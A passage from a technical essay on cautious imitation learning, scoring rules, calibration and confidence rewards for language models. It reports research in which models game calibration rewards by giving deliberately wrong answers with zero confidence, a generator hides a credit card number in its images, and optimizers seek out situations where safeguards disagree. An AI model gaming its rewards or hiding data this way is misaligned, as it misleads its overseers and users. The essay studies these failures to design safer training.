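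With equal prior weights, the formula would limit the sum of cubes to about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to usefully limit the number of requests in this example. The travel agent's true policy was also one of the hypotheses, as the theory requires. Real people are harder to describe, and the authors acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires estimating the truth's prior weight, and they have no general method for doing that.

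Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learners that can make irreparable mistakes but can ask a mentor for help. They prove that in general a learner must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that a learner could master if no mistake were irreparable, both the rate of asking and the shortfall against the mentor can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also earn reward. These agents mostly follow a standard learning algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

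Frequent requests for help would be a serious problem in text generation. If the credible hypotheses left 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator would have only a 0.004% chance of finishing a 1,000-token answer without asking for help. An optimizer could need even more help, because the limit on requests applies to an imitator acting alone, and an optimizer may seek out situations where the hypotheses disagree.

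### The price of the guarantee

In the worst case, the pessimistic imitator gives every action zero probability, so no policy is close to it. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, and suggest that it then ask a person for help. To encourage it to act when it can, they suggest giving interrupted sequences a value of zero.

A second drawback is that the guarantee keeps the optimizer close to human behavior. Cohen and colleagues expect performance somewhat above the human level but offer no way to reach the best possible results. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' robot experiments, posterior cloning helped by adding probability where the demonstrator's behavior was uncertain. The pessimistic imitator removes probability there, so it could block similar improvements.

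The largest obstacle is the computation needed to keep track of all the credible hypotheses. Nobody knew how to do this for a large model when the paper appeared, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their remedy. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might stand in for the hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because the networks could all miss the same possibility.

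### Does normal behavior extrapolate as well as reward?

Some critics of the argument doubt that imitation is at a special disadvantage in new situations. They say that if a system can work out from past rewards what would earn reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out from past behavior what would be normal there.

One reply is that a person might readily reward a system for winning a chess game or curing malaria, even if it took steps that the person would never have taken. This answers the objection but also gives the remedy a greater downside, since some of those unfamiliar steps are valuable.

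The theorem does not require reward to extrapolate better. Suppose a model identifies normal behavior in a new situation with 99.9% confidence and leaves 0.1% on an act that would earn the maximum reward. An optimizer can make that act certain with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the model, and this figure rises only slowly as the model extrapolates better. The objection is stronger against the claim that more data barely helps, because a real network might become confident about normal behavior much faster than Solomonoff induction does.

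### Later attempts to make caution practical

Later work keeps the idea of holding back when hypotheses disagree, but has not produced a tractable version of the pessimistic imitator. The closest method that runs on real models is consensus sampling (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*). It replaces the hypotheses with $k$ separate models, at least $s$ of which are safe, though the developer need not know which.

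The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average across all $k$ models. For example, with two models and $s=1$, if one model gives an output a probability of 40% and the other gives it 10%, the chance of acceptance is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. After $R$ rejections, the algorithm returns nothing. For any set of bad outputs, the chance of returning one is at most $R$ times the average chance under the $s$ safest models.

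When $s=1$, the rule uses the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does. In a small test with three image generators, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the algorithm with $s=2$ returned no tampered images for the 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with a limit of one draw and on none with a limit of four. The tampering was unusually easy to catch because the generator responsible gave zero probability to every image except its own.

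Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between two safe language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the output, so the algorithm would return no output almost every time on long texts. They expect better results with short, constrained answers such as chemical formulas.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, reduce the number of hypotheses that a system must check. Their learner runs one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small group of other policies, called validators, would act differently. In the simplest case, each policy always takes the same action in a given situation. If 99 validators and one extra policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, all 100 are equally likely to be the first to disagree with the running policy. The extra policy therefore disagrees before any validator does at most 1% of the time.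 The number of validators needed depends on the acceptable error rate, not on the number of possible policies.

The method can also be used, with weaker guarantees, when no candidate policy exactly matches the expert. But it needs recordings of the situations the expert encounters in the new environment, though not of the expert's actions, and no such recordings exist for an unprecedented event.

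*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) puts the caution into the optimizer instead of the base model. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to $-1$ or below. With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ from then on is enough to trigger the handover.

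Here, the reasoning in the earlier proof works in the agent's favor. The agent's hypotheses include programs in which everything is normal until $E$ first happens, and every reward after that is $-L$. Past data cannot rule out these programs, so the agent avoids causing $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for some constant $C$, if $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, the optimizing policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does.

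Each additional bit needed to describe $E$ doubles the required $L$. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an $L$ of about $10^{30}$ or more, and Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on how often the agent defers to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to $L$. The agent also avoids good events that no mentor has caused, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. The exact agent is impossible to compute, and they leave computable approximations to future work.

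## Does the loss or the lack of data fill the tail?

Critics of the log loss often blame it for the probability that models spread over unlikely continuations. The pessimistic imitator is based on a different explanation, that models spread this probability because they have too little data to rule those continuations out. If that is right, a predictor trained with another strictly proper scoring rule should have much the same tail.

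### The best report under uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster has several hypotheses about the next token. Hypothesis $h$ has weight $w_h$ and predicts the distribution $q_h$. The expected score of a report $p$ is the weighted average of its expected scores under the hypotheses:

$$\sum_h w_h\,S(p,q_h)=\sum_i\Big(\sum_h w_h\,q_{h,i}\Big)S(p,i)=S(p,\bar q)$$

Here $\bar q$ is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. Under any strictly proper rule, $S(p,\bar q)$ is highest only at $p=\bar q$, so this forecaster's best report is $\bar q$ under the log, Brier and spherical scores.

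For example, a model might put 90% weight on a hypothesis under which some token never appears and 10% on one under which it appears half the time. The best report for that token is then 5% under all three rules, even though the token is probably impossible. The pessimistic imitator would report zero if it treated both hypotheses as credible.

How fast the tail shrinks depends on the prior, the weights the forecaster starts with. One common prior acts like a single earlier observation divided evenly among the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. After $n$ examples, $n_i$ of them token $i$, the forecaster's probability for that token is

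$$\frac{n_i+1/V}{n+1}$$

With a large vocabulary, the unseen tokens keep a total probability of about $1/(n+1)$. A prior worth one observation for every token, like the one in Wagenmaker and colleagues' robot example, gives a very different total. The next table shows this total when $V$ is 50,000 and every example has been the same token.

| Examples seen | Prior worth one observation in total | Prior worth one observation per token |
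|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 99.99% |
| 99 | 1% | 99.8% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 83% |

Replacing the log score with the Brier score would not change any number in this table.

### Estimating the probability of the unseen

The data give some evidence about how much probability to assign to unseen outcomes. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. They estimated the total probability of unseen outcomes as the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a phrase occurs 200 times in a corpus and 30 different words follow it exactly once each, the words that have never followed it have an estimated total probability of 15%.

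This works because an observation can be removed at random and treated as new. Its outcome is missing from the remaining data exactly when that outcome occurred only once. The share of observations whose outcomes occurred only once therefore estimates the chance that a new observation will have an unseen outcome.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/n$ and proves that no estimator can do better than $0.25/n$. With 10,000 observations, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points. With only a few observations, the estimate is nearly useless. If a context occurs only once in the corpus, its one continuation has been seen once, so the estimated probability of an unseen continuation is 100%. If the context occurs three times, followed by the same word each time, the estimate is zero. Most long contexts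 are this rare, so a language model has to use evidence from similar contexts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect the estimate to false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in an error-free corpus appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their general result, without prompts, is

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\,m-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

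where $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. To find $m$, use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal E|$. Then $m$ is the share of mistakes it makes on an even mixture of real text and random falsehoods. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the model's total probability for the accepted statements and their true total.

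A model that knows nothing about birthdays might give every date the same probability for every person. It accepts no statements, so $m$ is one half and $\delta$ is zero. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, which matches the model's actual rate. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but $\delta$ would be close to 1, so the formula would give no useful bound.

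The inequality holds for any base model trained with any loss, so changing the loss can reduce errors only by improving the classification or by moving the model away from the true frequencies. *Innovation* (2026) proves a weaker bound that still applies to some larger training sets. This bound also relates a calibrated model's rate of false statements to the probability of the unseen facts.

### When the loss does change the tail

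Training searches for the single model with the lowest loss on the corpus rather than averaging over hypotheses. If the model is unrestricted, the one with the lowest loss has no tail. For example, suppose the model is a table that stores a separate probability for every pair of adjacent words. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* notes that the training text gets the highest probability when the table contains the observed frequencies. Pairs absent from the corpus then get zero probability, which *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models* calls "fatal in most applications".

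The Brier and spherical scores would produce the same table, because the average score on a corpus is the expected score under the observed frequencies. Even the log loss sets no minimum probability for tokens that never occur.

The rules favor different settings when a model cannot match the frequencies. Suppose three tokens follow a context 90%, 0% and 10% of the time, and a small model has one adjustable number, the ratio of each token's probability to the previous token's. The model can raise the third token's probability only by also raising the second's, even though the second token never occurs. The best settings under each rule are as follows.

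| Loss | First token (true 90%) | Second token (true 0%) | Third token (true 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 82.6% | 14.7% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 94.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Spherical | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Here the log loss fills the tail with junk, because assigning the third token zero probability would make the loss infinite. Brier training leaves less than half as much junk but assigns almost no probability to a token that occurs one time in ten, and spherical training assigns that token none. Networks share parameters among contexts and tokens in much more complicated ways, so the critics' claim is most plausible for a network that is small relative to its data.

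Unfinished training can have the opposite effect. The Brier loss pushes only weakly on observed tokens that still have tiny probabilities, so a Brier model stopped early could easily have the wider tail. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues' models learned more slowly from scratch with the Brier loss than with the log loss.

What fills the tail also changes during training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that early in training, several models' predictions approached the overall frequencies of words, then the frequencies of word pairs. The predictions later moved away from both as the models learned to use more context.

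### What networks predict on unfamiliar inputs

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar return to simple averages in trained networks. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move toward the constant that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input.

They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The shifts included blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new users. The three losses were the log loss for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and a version of the log loss for predicting a number together with its uncertainty. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the predictions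 were to the constant.

Each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers, called features, by a table of weights and adds a fixed list of numbers, the biases. In the researchers' explanation, training makes the weights respond strongly to a few patterns common in the training data. Features from an unfamiliar input match these patterns less well and shrink as they pass through later layers, so the output depends mostly on the biases. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant. They also proved parts of this explanation for simplified networks.

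Exceptions included images altered to fool a digit classifier, which produced larger features and moved its predictions away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages moved toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained scattered noisy pixels. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

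Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, discuss when to expect this behavior. A softmax keeps outputs between 0 and 1, and many networks contain layers that limit the size of their features. Networks that predict a number of any size from a few inputs have neither limit. One that learned to square numbers between −3 and 3 returned about 1,100 for an input of 200, when the right answer is 40,000. They regard returning to a constant as another failure to learn the underlying rule, and in some respects a more dangerous one, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than a wild answer.

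The best constant prediction is the same for every strictly proper scoring rule. If $f$ is the distribution of labels in the training data, the average score of a constant prediction $p$ is $S(p,f)$, which is highest only at $p=f$. A classifier that returns to its best constant therefore predicts the overall label frequencies, whether it learned with the log, Brier or spherical loss. The rules could still differ in how quickly predictions approach those frequencies, and Kang and colleagues' classifiers used only the log loss.

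Under the linear loss and its relatives, the best constant prediction is more concentrated than the label frequencies. If "the" is the most common token in a corpus, at 5%, the best constant prediction under the linear loss gives it 100%. If networks trained with these losses also revert to their best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, they would be more confident on those inputs than the label frequencies justify.

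Language models show signs of the same tendency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the predictions of Pythia 410M, a small open model, were closer to the overall token frequencies when the model was less certain. The researchers found units in the last layer that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This suggests that an uncertain model spreads its probability mostly over common words, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' smoothing model spreads it almost evenly.

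A single constant is too simple for text, however. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (2021) tested models on contexts in which the most recent words suggested one continuation and the wider context suggested another. A mixture of two predictors, one using only the recent words and the other using only the wider context, best described the models' predictions. A model that fails to follow the subject of an unfamiliar question can therefore still give most of its probability to words that fit the grammar.

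### Giving the model an option to abstain

Changing the best constant can make a network cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It then took the action with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common labels, choosing a label without looking at the image gives an average reward of $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$. The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, the network abstained more often and got a much higher reward than an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

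The scoring rule is only part of the difference between the two systems. A program could also use an ordinary classifier's probabilities to abstain, by declining to answer whenever the top probability was below, say, 80%. The researchers built a version of this, using unfamiliar images to calibrate the classifier and set the best threshold. Developers would not normally have such images in advance, so the researchers treated this version as an upper limit on performance.

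Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to Llama 2 7B, an open language model, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that a fine-tuned model falls back on the best constant for the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data, not for all the examples. In one test, the right answers to familiar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the labels on unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. The model's predictions on new questions moved toward that split as the questions became less familiar.

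In another test, researchers labeled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to new unfamiliar questions. When they instead put the same number of these labels on random questions, how often the model said "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar the question was.

They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averages −1.75. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and increasingly abstained when that reward was 0.

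If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-\lambda$ and abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 4 sets this threshold at 80%. With a penalty of 1, as *TIAR* (2026) notes, the threshold is 50% however hard the questions are. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) lets the developer choose the threshold $\tau$ directly by giving $1-\tau$ for a right answer and $-\tau$ for a wrong one. It cautions that this gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its own chance of being right accurately.

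Training can also make a model abstain on everything. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model answered about 70% of a set of numerical problems correctly, so answering and abstaining would have the same expected reward at a penalty of 2.34 for a wrong answer. At 1.25 times that penalty, the model still answered 94% of the time, because its accuracy on the problems it attempted soon rose above 75%, the new threshold for answering. At four times the penalty, both training runs abstained at least 99% of the time, even on problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar problem with rewards of +1, −1 and 0, in which a model settles on abstaining early in training, before it has explored the correct answers.

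### An experiment to separate the two causes

A direct test would use an artificial language whose rules determine which tokens can follow each context. Researchers would train identical networks on the same text with the log, Brier, spherical and linear losses, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They would then test the networks on contexts seen thousands of times, contexts seen three times or once, new combinations of familiar tokens, and contexts containing new tokens.

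For each context, they would measure the total probability on impossible tokens and on rare but legal ones. Because they would know how the language was made, they could also calculate what an ideal Bayesian forecaster would predict from the same data. If missing data cause the tail probability, networks trained with any strictly proper loss should stay near that prediction, and their probability on impossible tokens should shrink together as examples accumulate. If the log loss is the cause, networks trained with it should keep more probability on impossible tokens than the others, however familiar the context is. Varying the networks' size and training time would show how much of any difference comes from limited models or unfinished training.

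The closest published experiment is in *MixCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers made artificial languages in which each token depends only on the one before, and in one set they made half of all token pairs impossible. They trained small neural networks on 50,000 sequences with six losses. One was the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over the model's own output and heavily penalizes output that is impossible in the true language. Another, MixCE, is in practice a weighted sum of the log and linear losses. The totals below are the average probability the researchers report for an impossible token, multiplied by the number of such tokens.

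| Vocabulary size | Log loss | MixCE | Log loss with reverse KL | Reverse KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 7.1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 44% | 43% | 0.06% |

With 1,000 tokens, a network that had learned nothing would put 50% on impossible tokens, so 44% is a very poor result. A lack of data is an unlikely cause, because by a rough count the training text contained more than 10,000 examples of what followed a typical token, enough for a simple table of counts to do far better. The small network or its training is a more likely cause.

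The loss made a large difference at 100 tokens, where adding the reverse KL divergence removed most of the junk and also brought the model closer to the true language overall. At 1,000 tokens, reverse KL alone removed nearly all the junk, but only by discarding most of the real possibilities too. Both losses require the true probabilities, which nobody has for ordinary text. MixCE, which doesn't require them, barely changed the amount of junk.

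MixCE had a clearer effect when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on ordinary text. For the largest model on Wikipedia articles, the best top-p setting was 0.87 after log-loss training and 0.99 after MixCE, which suggests that the tail needed less cutting after MixCE. At these settings, the two models' MAUVE scores were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.97.

That experiment did not include the Brier or spherical loss, or vary how familiar the test contexts were. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did vary familiarity in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. They trained models on a small set of Wikipedia articles and tested them on increasingly different text. They also tried inserting a few synonyms at random places in the preceding text, during both training and generation. The MAUVE scores for GPT-2, sampled without a cut, were as follows.

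| Training method | Wikipedia | Web pages | Stories from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Brier | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Log loss with synonyms | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Brier with synonyms | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Without the synonyms, switching between the log and Brier losses changed the MAUVE scores by no more than the margin of error, while the change of subject matter lowered both scores by more than 80%. But MAUVE is computed on whole passages, so these scores do not measure how much probability was in the tail. Cen and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial language and checked their predictions against the true probabilities after tokens absent from the training data. The synonym method reduced the error, but they used only the log loss in this experiment.

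*Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) measured junk directly in a task with known rules. Its models wrote out the grammatical structure of sentences using a small set of labels and brackets, but their vocabulary also contained about 32,000 tokens that were never legal. Models that predicted the full structure put an average of 15.7% of their probability on illegal tokens for one collection of speech and 11.7% for another. Models that also received the brackets as input put at most 0.001% there. A softmax could evidently make the tail negligible when the task was easier.

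Ordinary language models have impossible continuations that could serve the same purpose. A tokenizer normally splits a given string in only one way. In an example from *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024), "catt" always becomes "cat" and "t", so the sequence "c", "at", "t" never occurs in training. Trained models give such sequences very low probabilities, though never zero. Comparing those probabilities across models trained with different losses would test how the loss affects one kind of junk, without requiring an artificial language.

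## Calibration, and which rules can be gamed

Few experiments measure junk probability directly, and many more measure calibration. A strictly proper loss guarantees calibration at its optimum, because the optimum is the true distribution, which is calibrated. However, real models don't reach that optimum.

### When a proper loss gives calibration

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with the log loss can leave a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data. The common view, stated in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), is that this training promotes calibration when the data represent the task. The 2023 paper's counterexample uses logistic regression, which can only fit an S-shaped curve. Half the cases have the label 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have the label 1 and inputs spread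 evenly from −1 to 3. Where the ranges overlap, the true chance of a 1 is 50%, but the curve with the lowest log loss rises throughout the overlap and reaches about 81% at an input of 1. A model that predicted 50% for every input would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its stated probabilities would lower its expected loss. If events that a model rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, changing every 70% to 60% would lower the log loss on those events by 0.023 nats. A large network can easily learn such a correction, so a well-trained one has probably already made it.

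Loss on new data is what matters here. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so no correction would have lowered their training loss, yet they were overconfident on new images. Language models train on so much text that their training loss is close to their loss on new text.

This argument is weakest in the tail. If a model gives a token a probability of 1 in 10,000 but the token occurs 1 time in 20,000, correcting the error lowers the log loss by only 0.000015 nats per prediction and the Brier loss by 0.000000005. Training strongly pushes the model to fix tail errors only when one correction fixes many tokens at once.

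### Measured calibration by loss

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models trained on tokens are also calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated, nor were models tuned to follow instructions.

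Their explanation extends the argument about easy corrections. To become less confident in "Paris", a model must lower the probability of every sentence that gives that answer, starting with the first token. It can do this only if it can predict, before writing, how likely it is to answer "Paris", which it usually can't do if it hasn't yet worked out its answer.

Further training with the log loss can also damage calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned models on example instructions and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. The table gives this error in percentage points, with and without label smoothing, which spread 10% of each training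 target evenly over the vocabulary.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Log loss | Log loss with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 34.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 34.1 | 2.0 |

Accuracy changed by about one point at most. Smoothing helped much less in some small models with large vocabularies, whose last layers cannot concentrate probability enough to become overconfident.

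These results concern the probabilities of the answer choices, and the same smoothing is harmful in the tail. A model that fully minimized the smoothed loss would pick a token at random from the whole vocabulary about one time in ten. Fine-tuning may stop well before that point, but a model can score better on calibration for multiple-choice questions and still generate more junk tokens.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison for the Brier loss in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether another model's answers were correct, once with the log loss and once with the Brier loss. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

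| Training questions | Test questions | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (factual) | HotpotQA | 7 | 9 |
| HotpotQA (factual) | six other datasets | 24 | 33 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | five other datasets | 33 | 27 |

Neither loss was consistently better, and the change of subject mattered far more than the choice of loss. However, the task has only two outcomes, so the results don't show how either loss spreads probability over a vocabulary.

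Evidence for the focal loss comes mainly from image classifiers. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the loss improved calibration. The focal loss is improper, and its optimum is flatter than the true distribution. It can therefore offset a network's overconfidence, but it would make a perfectly trained network underconfident.

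### What sharpening does to stated probabilities

Losses that sharpen the distribution have the opposite effect. The local loss $(1-p^a)/a$ with $a=0.5$ squares the odds at its optimum, so the model assigns 84.5% to an outcome with a true chance of 70%, and 98.8% to one with a true chance of 90%. In the tail, it assigns 0.01% to an event with a true chance of 1%.

For $a$ below 1, sampling at a temperature of $1/(1-a)$, here 2, would undo this distortion and restore the true probabilities. The linear loss puts all probability on the most likely outcome, so at its optimum no temperature can recover the other outcomes' probabilities. A model that stops short of the optimum needs a different temperature, which developers would have to estimate from new data.

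Sharpening can also improve one kind of calibration while making predictions worse. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their log loss on human text. The two should match, but entropy rose as the generated text got longer, while log loss stayed level or fell slightly. For Qwen2.5 base models, both instruction tuning and the temperature changes tested reduced entropy and corrected this drift, but they also raised the log loss and made the text less diverse.

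### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

In the work described so far, the model predicts an outcome it cannot influence. Developers also use scoring rules as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model gives an answer and then states its confidence $c$ that the answer is right. The model can then improve its score by choosing an answer whose correctness is easy to predict, which is easiest when the answer is deliberately wrong.

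A model can game a reward that scores only its stated confidence. It gets a perfect Brier score if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training with only the Brier reward, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

They therefore added 1 point for a correct answer. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c=p$, the expected reward is

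$$p-\big[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\big]=p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This always rises with $p$, so a better answer always pays more. With a log term in place of the Brier term, the expected reward is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which starts at zero, falls to −0.31 at $p=0.27$, and returns to zero only at about $p=0.65$. Below 65%, the model earns more by giving a wrong answer on purpose with zero confidence than by trying honestly.

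The spherical score gives $p+\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. The next table subtracts 1 from this so that all the rewards start at zero.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | With Brier | With log | With spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.006 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.21 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.003 | 0.39 |
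| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

All the columns follow from one condition, which is that better answers always raise the expected reward if the reward for being right is never lower than the reward for being wrong at the same stated confidence. When $p$ rises slightly, some probability moves from being wrong to being right, and adjusting $c$ has no first-order effect because $c=p$ was already the best report. The slope of the expected reward is therefore the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong, both at confidence $p$. For Brier the difference is $2p$. For spherical it is $1+(2p-1)/\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$, which is positive for every $p$ above zero. For the log score it is $1+\ln(p/(1-p))$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

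Some versions of the Brier score double the penalty, which makes the expected reward $2p^2-p$. A deliberately wrong answer then scores higher than any honest answer with confidence below 50%.

Developers can make the log reward safe by reducing its weight and limiting the confidences a model may state. With weight $k$, the slope is nonnegative as long as $p$ is at least $1/(1+e^{1/k})$. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tried $k=0.19$, which is safe for confidences above 1 in 203. For a confidence of 1 in 10,000 to be safe, the weight would have to fall to 0.11. Making the reward safe therefore requires limiting the sensitivity to tiny probabilities that the log score's defenders value in a training loss.

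The log rule causes trouble only because it sets no limit on the penalty for low confidence in a right answer. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. This rule keeps the unlimited penalty for confident errors but limits the penalty for low confidence in right answers, so better answers always earn a higher reward.

Safe rewards can still slow learning on hard questions. Under the Brier reward, a correct answer given with 1% confidence earns 0.02 points instead of 1. If a model rarely solves a problem and its confidence is accordingly low, training reinforces the rare correct solution only weakly at first, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

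### Experiments with these rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They tested the model on questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
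|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 7 points | 53.6% | 21 points |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it only roughly halved the error, to 21 points, so training can calibrate a model in one subject and leave it overconfident in others.

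The log reward did not lead to obvious gaming here, but it did in a simpler task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to guess the next one. With the log reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% with the Brier reward.

Tan and colleagues found gaming on ordinary questions too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and tested it on the same kind of question. Its accuracy was as follows.

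| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| With log at weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

As the theory predicts, the log reward did more damage than the doubled Brier reward, and both did proportionally more damage on harder questions. Damani and colleagues might have missed some selective gaming because their HotpotQA test included all the necessary paragraphs, but accuracy also held up on their other datasets. They suspect that gaming depends on the data and model size.

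On a harder mathematics dataset, the log and doubled Brier rewards both reduced accuracy to about zero, compared with 39% to 53% for correctness alone. The incentive to answer wrongly doesn't fully explain this drop, because both rewards still favor an honest answer that has a good chance of being right. The reward with half the log penalty creates no such incentive but also lowered accuracy, to between 23% and 33%, so a reward with the right optimum can evidently still make training harder.

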